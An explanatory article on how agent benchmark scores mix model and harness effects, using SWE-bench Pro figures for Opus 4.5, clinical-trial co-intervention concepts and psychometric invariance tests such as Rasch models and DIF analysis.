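# Separating model capability from harness effects in evaluations of AI agents

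## What an agent's score measures

An AI agent uses a language model to work on a task over many steps. It runs commands, reads files or searches the web, then uses the results to decide what to do next. The model itself only produces text, so software called the harness (many papers write "scaffold") turns that text into actions and passes the results back. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each one. The score is the share of tasks that the model and harness complete together, but rankings and announcements usually list it under the model's name alone.

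*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's November 2025 model, on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from the data company Scale AI. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in the standardized harness used for Scale's leaderboard and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole gap of 9.5 percentage points to the harness, on the ground that nothing else changed.

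The first number comes from Scale's own run of the model on the benchmark's 731 public tasks, using the open-source harness SWE-agent. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard reports the result as 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60 points. The second number is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from a web page by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, but by November 2026 Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* page no longer had it. An April 2026 chart by the software company Quesma (2026) lists it among self-reported scores but doesn't give a turn limit or reasoning setting.

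Other evaluators have run the same model on the public tasks, and their results fall in between. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports runs by Augment Code, which has a rival harness, Auggie. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports runs by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, using Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line.

| Harness around Opus 4.5 | Origin of the figure | Tasks solved |
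|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale Labs | 45.89% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code, in Joobandi | 49.75% |
| Cursor | Augment Code, in Joobandi | 50.21% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Not named | Anthropic, as quoted by CAIS | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Augment Code, in Joobandi | 51.80% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported, in Quesma | 55.4% |

Claude Code's two scores are more than five points apart, while the three harnesses that Augment Code ran side by side differ by only two points. Augment Code had a commercial reason to want Claude Code to score low, so its figure for Claude Code is somewhat suspect too. But if that figure is about right, Claude Code's advantage over SWE-agent drops from 9.5 points to 3.9, barely more than the margin of error Scale reports for its own figure.

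The runs may also have differed in ways unrelated to the harness, such as how long the model could reason before each step. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an official Anthropic result for Opus 4.5 at a "64k thinking setting", meaning up to roughly 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Scale's leaderboard marks the later Opus 4.6 as a "thinking" run but not Opus 4.5, so the 45.9% may come from a run that allowed less reasoning. Scale also let most models take 250 turns but stopped some at 50. Technical faults can also affect scores. Baronio and colleagues, who build coding agents at Cognition, had to fix several in their own runs of this benchmark, including missing software packages, timeouts that worked differently across harnesses, and graders that ran out of memory. The harness probably explains some of the 9.5 points,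 but the published figures don't show how much.

### One task, from prompt to grade

A single task can show where the harness comes in. Joobandi describes a SWE-bench Pro problem in which the agent must fix how Ansible, an open-source program for configuring servers, handles the password-hashing method bcrypt.

Before the agent starts, a third piece of software, the evaluation runner, creates a container, an isolated environment that works like a small separate computer. The container holds Ansible's code from before its developers fixed the problem. The runner also sets limits on computing resources, time and internet access. CAIS gave each container eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, allowed 100 minutes per task, and blocked access to GitHub, where the developers' fix is public.

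Next the harness assembles the prompt, which contains general instructions, a description of each tool, and the text of the task. The model doesn't control any of this. If the harness's designers include a list of the files in the repository, the model can use it from the start. Otherwise, it has to request one.

The model then writes a reply, choosing how to interpret the request, where to look first, and which tool to call with what input. Suppose it calls a search of the code for the word "bcrypt". The harness determines what kind of search is available. Terminus-2 provides the standard command-line text search, while Auggie provides an index that can find code by meaning. According to Joobandi, the difference mattered on this task. Text search easily turned up the high-level functions, and most agents stopped there, but the repair belonged in a low-level utility that one of the tests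 calls directly. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it illustrates why model and harness effects are hard to separate. A more persistent model might have found the utility with text search, and a better search tool might have led a less persistent model to it, but the score records the same failure in both cases.

The model's reply is only text, so the harness has to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases: a final answer, a tool call, and text that fits no expected format. In the last case, one harness may return an error message and let the model try again, while another may stop. When the call is valid, the harness runs it and puts the output into the next prompt, often after editing it. If a search returns four thousand lines, for example, the model may receive only the first two hundred.

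The record grows with each turn until it no longer fits into the context window, the amount of text that the model can read at once. The harness then has to shorten the record, for example by dropping the oldest turns or by having the model write a summary and continue from that. The model keeps no memory of its own between turns, so if the summary leaves out a utility file that the model opened an hour earlier, the model has no record of opening it.

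Zhang and colleagues express this as a formula. Let *s* be everything the agent has accumulated by a given step, and let *c* be the harness's rule for choosing what to show the model. The model's next action *a* is a random draw from a probability distribution, *a* ~ π(· | *c*(*s*)), where π stands for the model. The distribution depends on *s* only through *c*(*s*), so the harness influences every action the model takes. Because the action is a random draw, two runs of the same system on the same task can also end differently. Zhang and colleagues infer that recovering from errors and staying coherent over a long run are properties of the harness, not the model. That seems too strong. When a model reads an error message and tries another approach, the harness supplied the message, but the model had to understand it and come up with the new approach.

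A run can end in several ways. The model may decide that it has finished, though a harness can make it check its work first. The harness may stop the run at a turn limit, so a model that would have found the bcrypt utility on turn 60 fails if the limit is 50. The runner's time limit may also expire. Some evaluators limit tokens too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation allows a model two million, not counting those it can reread from a cache.

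Finally, the runner collects the changed code and grades it without involving the model or the harness. Tests that failed before the repair must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. Scale counts the task as resolved only if both conditions hold. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that found the right utility but broke something else scores zero, the same as an agent that never found it.

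### The terms, and three benchmarks

Writers in this field use the vocabulary loosely. Joobandi, for one, uses "harness" for Scale's grading code, which is part of the evaluation runner. The distinctions matter enough to fix the words:

- The **model** is the trained language model at a stated reasoning-effort setting, without the software around it. On this definition Opus 4.5 with long reasoning and Opus 4.5 without it count as two models.
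- The **harness** is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, the management of context, the control loop and the stopping rules. Claude Code is a native harness for Opus 4.5, since the same company built both. SWE-agent served Scale as a reference harness, one in which an evaluator runs many models so that the comparison holds it fixed.
- A **system** is one particular model in one particular harness. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code is one system and Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent is another.
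- The **evaluation runner** is the code that starts the tasks, enforces limits and grades the results.

A harness effect is the change in a score when the harness changes but the model and tasks stay the same. Zhang and colleagues present the 9.5-point difference as a harness effect, but it may also include other effects, given the doubts about reasoning settings and turn limits.

Much of the research on harness effects uses three other benchmarks. One is SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, with 500 human-reviewed tasks. Each task gives the agent a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the same two groups of tests grade the repair. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.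 This is a serious flaw for tracking progress, but it matters less when comparing two harnesses around one model, because the model's training is the same in both.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling a program from source or configuring a server, and tests check the state of the container after the agent finishes. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, reading attached files and some reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer, and the grader checks only whether the agent's answer matches it.

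### Three readings of one number

People interpret a score like 55.4% in different ways. Someone choosing between models takes it to describe Opus 4.5, while a company looking to buy a coding agent takes it to describe Claude Code running Opus 4.5. A commentator may cite it as a sign of how much automated programming has progressed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these interpretations and argue that only the buyer's is well defined.

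A buyer gets the model and harness together and need not care how much each contributed to the score. But even the buyer faces two figures for nominally the same system, 49.75% and 55.4%, and would have to know the settings behind each. Interpreting scores as evidence about the model alone takes information that no single score contains. To credit the model, one has to know how it would have done in a different harness. To read a rise in scores from one year to the next as progress in models, one has to know how much the harnesses improved over that time.

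How much this matters in practice is in dispute. Zhang and colleagues argue that scores often vary at least as much when the harness changes and the model stays fixed as when the model changes and the harness stays fixed. They limit this claim to long tasks with many rounds of tool use and to leading models of similar strength. They say it would be refuted by a grid of models and harnesses within those limits in which scores vary more across models than across harnesses. The restriction to similar models favors their claim, because models chosen for being close together will not differ much in score, whatever the harness does. The variation across harnesses depends just as much on selection, since a deliberately bare harness and an elaborate one will produce a wider range of scores than two polished commercial products.

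The opposing view is that an agent's score depends mostly on the model. This is hard to deny for models several generations apart, and Zhang and colleagues exclude such comparisons from their thesis. The more interesting version of this view is that, as models improve, they will keep their own notes and catch their own mistakes, and the harness will shrink to a thin layer that hardly affects the score. Zhang and colleagues reply that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. That is weak evidence, because a company may elaborate a harness to save money or please its users. Better evidence would come from running older and newer models in the same two harnesses and checking whether the difference in scores between the harnesses is smaller for the newer models.

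A third position is that the model's and the harness's contributions cannot be separated. Guo and colleagues treat performance as a property of the pairing, and on that view asking how much of the 55.4% belongs to the model makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area belongs to its width. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes products in use, but argue that anyone who compares models still has to isolate the model's contribution.

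Whether anyone can do so depends on the model-harness interaction, the part of a score that arises because a harness helps some models more than others. If Claude Code added nine points to every model, the rectangle would be the wrong picture. Each score would be the sum of a model's contribution and a harness's, and any one harness would rank the models correctly. If Claude Code instead added nine points to Claude models and took three away from a competitor's, the ranking would depend on the harness, and "the model's score" would have no definite value until someone specified the harness. We can't tell which case holds from the figures for Opus 4.5, because they cover only one model. Finding out requires a crossed design, in which several models each run in several of the same harnesses.

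## The harness as a co-intervention: what clinical trials teach

Medical researchers have long dealt with a version of this problem in clinical trials, which compare two treatments, or a treatment with a placebo, while patients still receive other care. If one group gets more of that care, the difference in outcomes reflects the extra care as well as the treatment. Researchers call this other care a co-intervention. *Proactive resilience programmes for improving resilience and psychological adaptation*, a protocol for a review of workplace training, counts a co-intervention as relevant if people receive it with or after the treatment under study, if it is related to which treatment they got, and if it predicts the outcome. A harness meets all three conditions when two companies each test their own model in their own harness.

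The resulting distortion is one kind of performance bias. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses that term for bias from departures from the intended treatments, including treatments outside the trial's plan. Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), an early catalogue of the ways a study can go wrong, lists related biases. In contamination bias, members of the control group accidentally get the experimental treatment. In therapeutic personality bias, a therapist who knows which patients get the treatment, and believes in it, influences their results. An engineer who tests their own harness against a rival's is in much the same position as that therapist.

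### Unequal care in a drug trial

The FIELD trial shows how extra care can make a result harder to interpret. It randomly assigned 9,795 people with type 2 diabetes to fenofibrate, a drug that improves blood fats, or to a placebo, and followed them for five years. The patients' own doctors could still prescribe other drugs, and many did as evidence for statins grew during the trial. An average of 17% of the placebo group took another lipid-lowering drug, usually a statin, compared with 8% of the fenofibrate group. The fenofibrate group had 11% fewer coronary events (heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.16).

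Simes, Voysey and colleagues (2010), in *A Novel Method to Adjust Efficacy Estimates*, estimated what the trial would have found without the imbalance. Doctors gave statins more often to patients at greater risk. In the placebo group, 57% of the fifth with the highest LDL cholesterol started lipid-lowering treatment, compared with 18% of the fifth with the lowest. Comparing patients who took statins with those who didn't would therefore have given a biased estimate of the drugs' effect. Simes and colleagues instead took the effect of statins from other randomized trials and applied it to each patient for the time they were on the drug. They also adjusted for other heart drugs and for patients who stopped taking fenofibrate. The estimated reduction in coronary events rose from 11% to 16% (P = 0.06), which still falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

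The trial was double-blind, so the doctors didn't know who was taking fenofibrate. Blinding didn't prevent the imbalance, probably because doctors were responding to their patients' cholesterol levels, which the drug affects.

Both percentages are useful, but for different purposes. The 11% estimates what happens when doctors add fenofibrate to ordinary care, including any changes in the other drugs they prescribe. The 16% estimates what fenofibrate would do if everyone took it and the other drugs were equal. Trialists call the first kind of study pragmatic and the second explanatory. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* notes that co-interventions need not concern pragmatic trialists much, since they are part of ordinary care. A comparison of two coding products, each with its own model and harness, is like a pragmatic trial. It helps a buyer choose between the products,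 but it doesn't show how much of the difference in results is due to the models.

Unequal care doesn't always change a trial's result much. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy, 22% of the placebo group and 18% of the treated group used statins, and adjusting for this moved the hazard ratio for coronary disease only from 0.99 to 0.96. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, examined 164 cardiovascular drug trials from five leading journals. About three-quarters of them didn't adequately report the other drugs their patients took, and these trials found somewhat larger benefits than the rest (a ratio of odds ratios of 1.08, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.15). Bührer and colleagues suspect that the poorly reported trials overestimate the benefit, whereas in FIELD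 the extra drugs hid some of it. Trials that report badly may have other faults too, so the 1.08 doesn't measure the effect of co-interventions. An undisclosed harness could likewise make a model's lead look larger or smaller than it is.

### Confounding and co-intervention

Confounding also makes two groups differ for reasons other than the treatment, but it begins before treatment. Cochrane defines it as the presence of common causes of treatment assignment and outcome. Sackett illustrates a closely related bias with studies of exercise after a heart attack. Among survivors who joined an exercise program, 7 of 66 had another heart attack, compared with 18 of 64 who didn't join. The joiners may have been healthier to begin with. When researchers randomly assigned survivors to endurance training or light recreation, the advantage disappeared: 28 of 387 in training had another heart attack,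 compared with 21 of 366 in recreation. Random assignment removes systematic differences that exist before treatment but doesn't control what happens afterwards, which is why FIELD could be properly randomized and still have an imbalance in statin use.

When the question is which model is better, a vendor's choice of harness resembles a co-intervention. The tasks correspond to the patients, and both models attempt the same tasks, so neither has an easier group, but each model comes with different software. This imbalance is far more severe than in FIELD, where most patients in both groups took no statin. When two companies publish scores for their own products, each model runs only in its own company's harness, so no statistical adjustment can separate the model's effect from the harness's effect from those runs alone.

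A company's choice of harness can confound estimates of how much the harness helps. Suppose an analyst compares public scores from an elaborate harness with those from a plain one, and companies use the elaborate harness mostly with their strongest models. Model strength then affects both the choice of harness and the score, so the analyst will attribute some of the models' effect to the harness.

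A harness can also hide a model's weaknesses. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* points out that patients who do badly at first in a trial may be more likely to get effective extra treatment, which shrinks the measured benefit of the drug. Engineers do something similar if they notice that a model often stops too early and add a step that makes it check its work. Two models may then score about the same because one of them gets more help.

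### Four scores from two models and two harnesses

Let Y(*m*, *h*) be the average score of model *m* in harness *h* over many reruns, since chance affects each run. The tasks and the limits on time and computing are fixed. Suppose one company reports 70% for model A in its own harness, a, and another reports 64% for model B in its own harness, b. The published gap is Y(A, a) − Y(B, b) = 6 points.

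Two further combinations are possible, though neither company has a reason to publish them. In this invented example they come out as follows:

| | A's harness (a) | B's harness (b) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 68 | 62 | 65 |

Getting from B's product to A's takes two changes, and the credit each one gets depends on their order. Changing the model first lowers the score from 64 to 60, and changing the harness then raises it to 70. That makes the model worth −4 points and the harness +10. Changing the harness first raises the score from 64 to 66, and changing the model then raises it to 70, which makes the harness worth +2 and the model +4. Averaging over both orders gives a model effect of 0 and a harness effect of 6. The two averages always add up to the published gap:

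Y(A, a) − Y(B, b) = ½[(70 − 66) + (60 − 64)] + ½[(70 − 60) + (66 − 64)] = 0 + 6

Model A scores 4 points higher than model B in A's harness and 4 points lower in B's, so the average model effect is zero even though the models aren't interchangeable. The interaction contrast is the difference between these two effects, 4 − (−4) = 8 points. If it were zero, either harness would do for comparing the models.

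The two published scores give no information about the interaction between model and harness. They would still be 70 and 64 if model A also scored 70 in B's harness and model B also scored 64 in A's, in which case the whole gap would be due to the difference between the models.

Borrowing a correction from elsewhere, as Simes and colleagues did for statins, is also unsafe. They assumed that a drug cuts risk by the same proportion whatever else the patient takes, and they had trial evidence that this is roughly true. The same kind of assumption can fail badly for harnesses. Suppose tests of model B show that A's harness adds 2 points more than B's. Subtracting 2 from model A's 70 predicts a score of 68 in B's harness, 4 points ahead of model B, but in the example model A scores 60 there, 4 points behind.

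For larger grids, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates an interaction residual for each pairing of model and harness. The residual is the pairing's figure minus the model's average, minus the harness's average, plus the overall average. The paper applies it to the share of runs that end normally with something to grade, but the formula works for task scores too. In the example, model A in its own harness gets 70 − 65 − 68 + 65 = +2. Model B in its own harness also gets +2, and both swapped pairings get −2, so each model has an advantage in its own harness that its average doesn't show.

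### No untreated condition

The comparison with medicine fails in one respect, because a model can't work on a task without some harness. Patients can go without a statin, so it makes sense to ask what fenofibrate would have done if none of them had taken one. For a model, there is no equivalent score without a harness to estimate.

A very simple harness doesn't solve this, because one that offers only a command line favors models whose training included a lot of command-line work. Even without tools, a language model needs software around it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) points out that the core of a language model is a function from a list of tokens to a list of numbers, one for each token that could come next. To get text out of it, someone has to choose how to split the input into tokens and how to pick each new token from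 the numbers, and these choices can change how well the model performs.

An evaluator therefore has to say which quantity a test is meant to estimate. Statisticians call this the estimand. Three remain available.

**Performance in a reference harness** is Y(*m*, *h*₀), where *h*₀ is the reference harness. It is the simplest quantity to measure, but in the 2×2 example, the models' ranking reverses depending on which of the two harnesses is used as *h*₀.

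**Average performance over a stated set of harnesses** is the sum of *w*(*h*)Y(*m*, *h*) over the set, where the weights *w*(*h*) add up to 1. Equal weights give both models 65 in the example. If A's harness gets weight *w* and B's gets 1 − *w*, model A's lead is 8*w* − 4 points, so which model leads depends on the weights. The weights might reflect how many people use each harness, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no standard way yet exists to sample harnesses or measure how different two of them are.

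*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a related definition, under which a model has a capability if its average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts stays above a baseline. Its notation allows each model its own distribution of prompts, which may be reasonable for deciding whether one model has a capability. In a comparison, however, this would bring back the original problem, because the models' performance could be averaged over different conditions.

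**Best attainable performance** is the highest Y(*m*, *h*) over all the harnesses that someone could build within a stated budget. It matters most when the question is whether anyone could get a model to do something dangerous. In the example, A's harness is the better of the two for both models, and with it model A leads by 70 to 66. The published gap of 6 overstates this lead because company B didn't use the better harness for its own model. An evaluator can try only some harnesses, so the best one found gives a lower bound on what the model can do, and a fair comparison requires a similar search for each model. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates the model's performance, so the evaluator needs to run the chosen harness again.

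| What the evaluator estimates | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in its own harness (published) | 70 | 64 | A leads by 6 |
| Reference harness: A's | 70 | 66 | A leads by 4 |
| Reference harness: B's | 60 | 64 | B leads by 4 |
| Equal average of the two | 65 | 65 | Tie |
| Best of the two | 70 | 66 | A leads by 4 |

### Does a model have a capability of its own?

The example might seem to confirm that performance belongs to the model and harness together, as Guo and colleagues hold, and that "the model's capability" refers to nothing. *When Agents Fail* adds that a harness has no fixed difficulty either, because an interface that suits one model may be awkward for another.

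Even the boundary between model and harness is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin propose counting surrounding software as part of the model if evaluators hold that software fixed in every test. On this view, if a model were only ever tested in its native harness, there would be no separate model capability to measure. They also think that when the surrounding software becomes complex enough, it is appropriate to treat the combination as a new model.

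A capability can belong to a model even if it shows only under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin rely on the distinction between competence and performance. They imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He does worse in a badly lit room and can't do it at all without some light, but the skill is still his. By their definition, roughly, a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", meaning that the task is the best explanation of the output. An evaluator can test for trying by checking that the answer changes when the question does and stays the same when only the wording changes. This test excludes a model that answers "57" to 23 + 34 because its prompt contains an instruction to say 57 whatever the question.

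The definition is closest to best attainable performance and has the same difficulty, which is that some harnesses do much of the task themselves. If a harness passes every sum to a calculator, the answers will change correctly with the numbers, and the test won't reveal that the model did no arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin could reply that adding the calculator makes it a different model, but then someone has to decide how much help a harness can give before the model counts as a different one.

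The reply succeeds against the claim that models have no capabilities of their own. With the tasks and limits fixed, the whole row of scores Y(*m*, ·), one for each possible harness, depends on the model, and replacing the model changes the row. But no single number sums up the row without a further choice of harness, weights or budget. Sometimes that choice doesn't affect the ranking: if model A beats model B in every harness in a stated set, it also wins on any weighted average over that set and on the best score within it. The dispute matters in practice when the rows cross, as they do in the 2×2 example, which is probably more likely for models of similar strength.

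### Remedies from trial design

**Standardized care.** Cochrane notes that when blinding is impossible, a trial can treat patients according to strict criteria that rule out extra treatments. Evaluators do the equivalent when they run every model in one reference harness. This identifies the difference Y(A, *h*₀) − Y(B, *h*₀) without assuming anything about how models and harnesses interact, but it can't show whether another harness would reverse the result.

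A weaker form of standardization fixes only the conditions outside the harness. *When Agents Fail* matches tool permissions, resource budgets and termination conditions across harnesses but leaves each harness's own prompts and control loop in place. This makes comparisons of whole systems fairer but doesn't by itself isolate the model's contribution.

A factorial trial of two drugs assigns patients to receive both, either one alone or neither, so that researchers can estimate each drug's effect and see whether the two interact. The counterpart for agents is a crossed design, which runs every model in every harness. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, computing environment, grading script and stopping rules held constant. Researchers can then estimate the average effects of model and harness and the interaction between them, but only for the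 harnesses tested.

Interactions also take more data to estimate than average effects. If each of the four scores has an independent margin of error of 3.6 points, about what Scale reports for Opus 4.5, the margin is also 3.6 points for the average model effect but 7.2 for the interaction contrast. An interaction of 8 points, large enough to reverse the ranking, would barely exceed the margin of error. Running all four systems on the same tasks should help, because a task that is hard for one system is usually hard for the others, so some of the error cancels.

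**Pragmatic and explanatory trials.** The remedy is to decide on the question before choosing the design. A pragmatic design tests each model in the harness its customers will use, and so measures the difference between two products. A claim that one model is better than another needs an explanatory design, which holds the harness fixed or varies it deliberately. The two designs can give opposite results without either being wrong, because they answer different questions.

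**Component network meta-analysis** pools many trials of medical treatments that combine different parts, such as education, exercises and phone calls, to estimate what each part contributes. Its simplest form assumes that a treatment's effect is the sum of the effects of its parts. If one trial compares education plus exercises with education alone, and another compares education with no treatment, the sum of their results estimates the effect of education plus exercises against no treatment, even though no trial made that comparison.

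A harness is a package of this kind, with parts such as a search tool, a method of shortening the record and a checking step. Pooling many experiments could estimate what each part adds, provided that the experiments share enough parts to link them and are otherwise similar. If two parts, such as a code index and a checking step, always occur together, pooling cannot show which of them helped. The simple additive version also assumes that a part adds the same amount whatever else is in the package. For agents, that amount would also have to be the same across models. An analyst who doubts this can add interaction terms only where experiments have tested the same part with different models.

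## Measurement invariance: does a test measure the same ability in every harness?

Psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, treats the problem differently. A trialist would count the harness as extra care that a model receives. A psychometrician would count it as a condition of the test, like the language of an exam paper, and would ask whether each task still measures the same ability under that condition. If it does, the test has measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which argues against giving AI systems tests made for people, take their definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. In plain notation it reads:

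F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

Here X is the test result, F is its probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". Once an evaluator knows a test taker's ability, also knowing their group should not change the prediction of the test result. Groups can still differ in their average scores if the difference comes from ability.

For agents, the harness takes the place of the group. If ability belongs to the model alone, almost any harness effect violates invariance, because the same model has a different chance of passing in each harness. The Stanford AIMS Lab instead treats the model and harness together as the test taker. On that view, a better harness can raise the system's ability without violating invariance, which fails only if the harness helps with some tasks more than the system's overall ability would predict. This choice affects what the statistics below can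 detect.

### Three levels of invariance

Tests rarely meet the full condition, so researchers also check weaker versions of it. These start from an equation for the result on each item *i* of a test:

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × ability + ε*ᵢ*

The intercept α*ᵢ* reflects how easy the item is, the loading λ*ᵢ* measures how strongly the result depends on ability, and ε*ᵢ* is noise. Each level of invariance requires more of the equation to match across groups.

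| Level | What matches in every harness | What an evaluator can compare across harnesses | A difference that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks measure which ability | The kind of ability, but no numbers | Web access turns a test of recall into a test of searching |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Gaps between models | A calculator lets weak models do sums as well as strong ones |
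| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The scores themselves | A missing tool makes one task harder for every model |

With metric invariance, an evaluator could compare two companies' progress. If company A's new model beats its predecessor by more in A's harness than company B's new model does in B's harness, A has improved more. But to say whose new model is better, the evaluator would need scalar invariance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, explains that total scores are not directly comparable without it. A leaderboard that lists each model in its own company's harness therefore relies on scalar invariance, the most demanding of the three levels.

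### The Rasch model

Agents usually pass or fail a task, and a straight-line equation would eventually predict pass rates above 100%. Item response theory (IRT) uses curves instead. It is a family of statistical models that estimate the test takers' abilities and the items' difficulties together from a table of results. The simplest member is the Rasch model:

logit P = ability − difficulty

P is the chance of passing, and logit P is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, ln(P / (1 − P)). Ability and difficulty share one scale, whose units are also called logits. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

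Suppose a task requires the agent to repair the layout of a web page. The task's difficulty is 0 and the model's ability is 1, so the model passes 73% of the time. Another harness has no browser, so the model must work out from the code what the page looks like. This raises the difficulty to 1 and lowers the pass rate to 50%. The other tasks don't need a browser, so their difficulty doesn't change. This is an example of differential item functioning (DIF), in which test takers of equal ability have different chances of passing the same task depending on their group.

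| Ability of the model | With a browser (difficulty 0) | Without a browser (difficulty 1) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 7 |

Without the browser, every model loses one logit, but the loss in percentage points depends on its starting score. Between models of ability 1 and 3, the interaction contrast on this task is 16 points, even though both lose the same amount on the logit scale. Some of the model-harness interaction in percentage scores may therefore be due solely to the ceiling at 100%.

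A ceiling effect can't reverse the ranking of two language models. In the Rasch model, the more able one has a better chance on every task in every harness, however the task difficulties change between harnesses, so its expected score is always higher. The same is true of any statistical model in which each language model has one fixed ability and more ability always helps. If the ranking really does reverse between harnesses, as in the 2×2 example, a single fixed ability can't describe each model. The models may differ in several abilities that the harnesses draw on to different degrees, which is a failure of configural invariance. Or the harness may change each model's abilities by a different amount.

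### How to test for DIF

The missing browser is a case of uniform DIF, because it changes the log odds by the same amount at every ability. In non-uniform DIF, the change varies with ability. The review *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives the difference in log odds between two groups as δ + γ × ability. The DIF is non-uniform when γ is nonzero.

A harness that supplies a checklist might have this effect. If the checklist adds 1 − 0.5 × ability to the log odds of passing a task of difficulty 0, the pass rate rises from 27% to 62% for a model of ability −1, and from 73% to 82% for a model of ability 1. At ability 2 the checklist makes no difference, and at ability 3 it lowers the pass rate from 95% to 92%, perhaps because the model's own plan was better.

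The Mantel-Haenszel test, which is best at finding uniform DIF, sorts test takers into bands by total score. It compares the two groups' odds of passing a task within each band, then combines the results into a single odds ratio, which is 1 if the task works the same way in both groups. For the missing browser, the ratio would be about 2.7 if the bands matched the models correctly on ability.

Logistic regression can look for both kinds of DIF at once. For one task and two harnesses, the analyst fits

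logit P = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × harness + β₃ × score × harness

where *harness* is 0 for one harness and 1 for the other. If β₃ is zero, a nonzero β₂ indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF.

Both tests depend on the score used to match models. Suppose the missing browser affects 40 tasks out of 100. Total scores in that harness fall, so the analyst matches its models with weaker ones in the other harness. The 40 tasks then look less affected than they are, and the other 60 look easier without a browser, even though its absence doesn't affect them. Analysts often try to fix the score by removing the flagged tasks and repeating the test. Wallin and Huang warn that this works only if the remaining tasks are unaffected.

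### When every task gets harder

The matching problem is worst when a harness affects every task equally. Suppose a harness cuts error messages short, which makes every task one logit harder. For a model of ability 1, a task of difficulty *b* now has difficulty *b* + 1, so the log odds of passing are 1 − (*b* + 1) = −*b*. A model of ability 0 in the better harness also has log odds of −*b*. The two models have the same chance of passing each task, so a DIF test that matches them on total score can't detect the harness effect. The results are equally consistent with a worse harness and a weaker model.

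Wallin and Huang illustrate this ambiguity with a five-item example. For one group, three items are unchanged, the fourth is 0.6 logits easier and the fifth is 0.8 logits easier. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item is the unchanged one will estimate the group's average ability 0.8 logits too high and conclude that the first three items are 0.8 logits harder. Both accounts predict exactly the same responses, so collecting more data from these groups could not reveal which is correct. The data show only how the items' difficulties changed relative to each other. The fifth became 0.8 logits easier compared with the first, but either could be the one that changed.

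Analysts can choose between these explanations by making an assumption about how the items changed, for example that the total absolute change across items is as small as possible. In the Rasch model, this means treating the median change as zero, which gives the right answer here because three of the five items didn't change. This assumption is doubtful for harnesses. A file search tool may matter for only some tasks, but a turn limit or a poor method of shortening the record could affect nearly all of them.

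The usual alternative is to choose anchor items, which the analyst has reason to believe work the same way in every group. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), for instance, uses four such questions to compare Black and White respondents to American surveys. Anchor tasks for harnesses might be short problems that need no tools and fit easily into the context window. Each harness would still add its own general instructions to these tasks, so an evaluator would have to check that the instructions made no difference.

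An evaluator can give the same model the test in both harnesses, a solution that is seldom available with people. If we define the model's ability as the same in both, a fall from 73% to 50% on tasks of difficulty 0 must come from the harness. On the Stanford lab's view, the same fall means that the system has become less able. An evaluator who wants to credit the model has to adopt the first view, and the data can't justify that choice.

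Evaluators can also use a model that ran in both harnesses to compare models that ran in only one. If the shared model's estimated ability is one logit lower in the second harness, they can add one logit to the estimate for every model tested only there. Other models may lose more or less than the shared model did, so it is safer to use several shared models and check that they all lose about the same amount.

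An equal shift does not change a ranking as long as every model runs in the same harness. On tasks of difficulty 0, models of ability 2, 1 and 0 score 88%, 73% and 50% in the better harness and 73%, 50% and 27% in the worse one. The order is the same, but an alarm threshold of 70% would flag two models in the better harness and only one in the worse. If the model of ability 2 ran in the worse harness and the model of ability 1 in the better one, both would score 73%.

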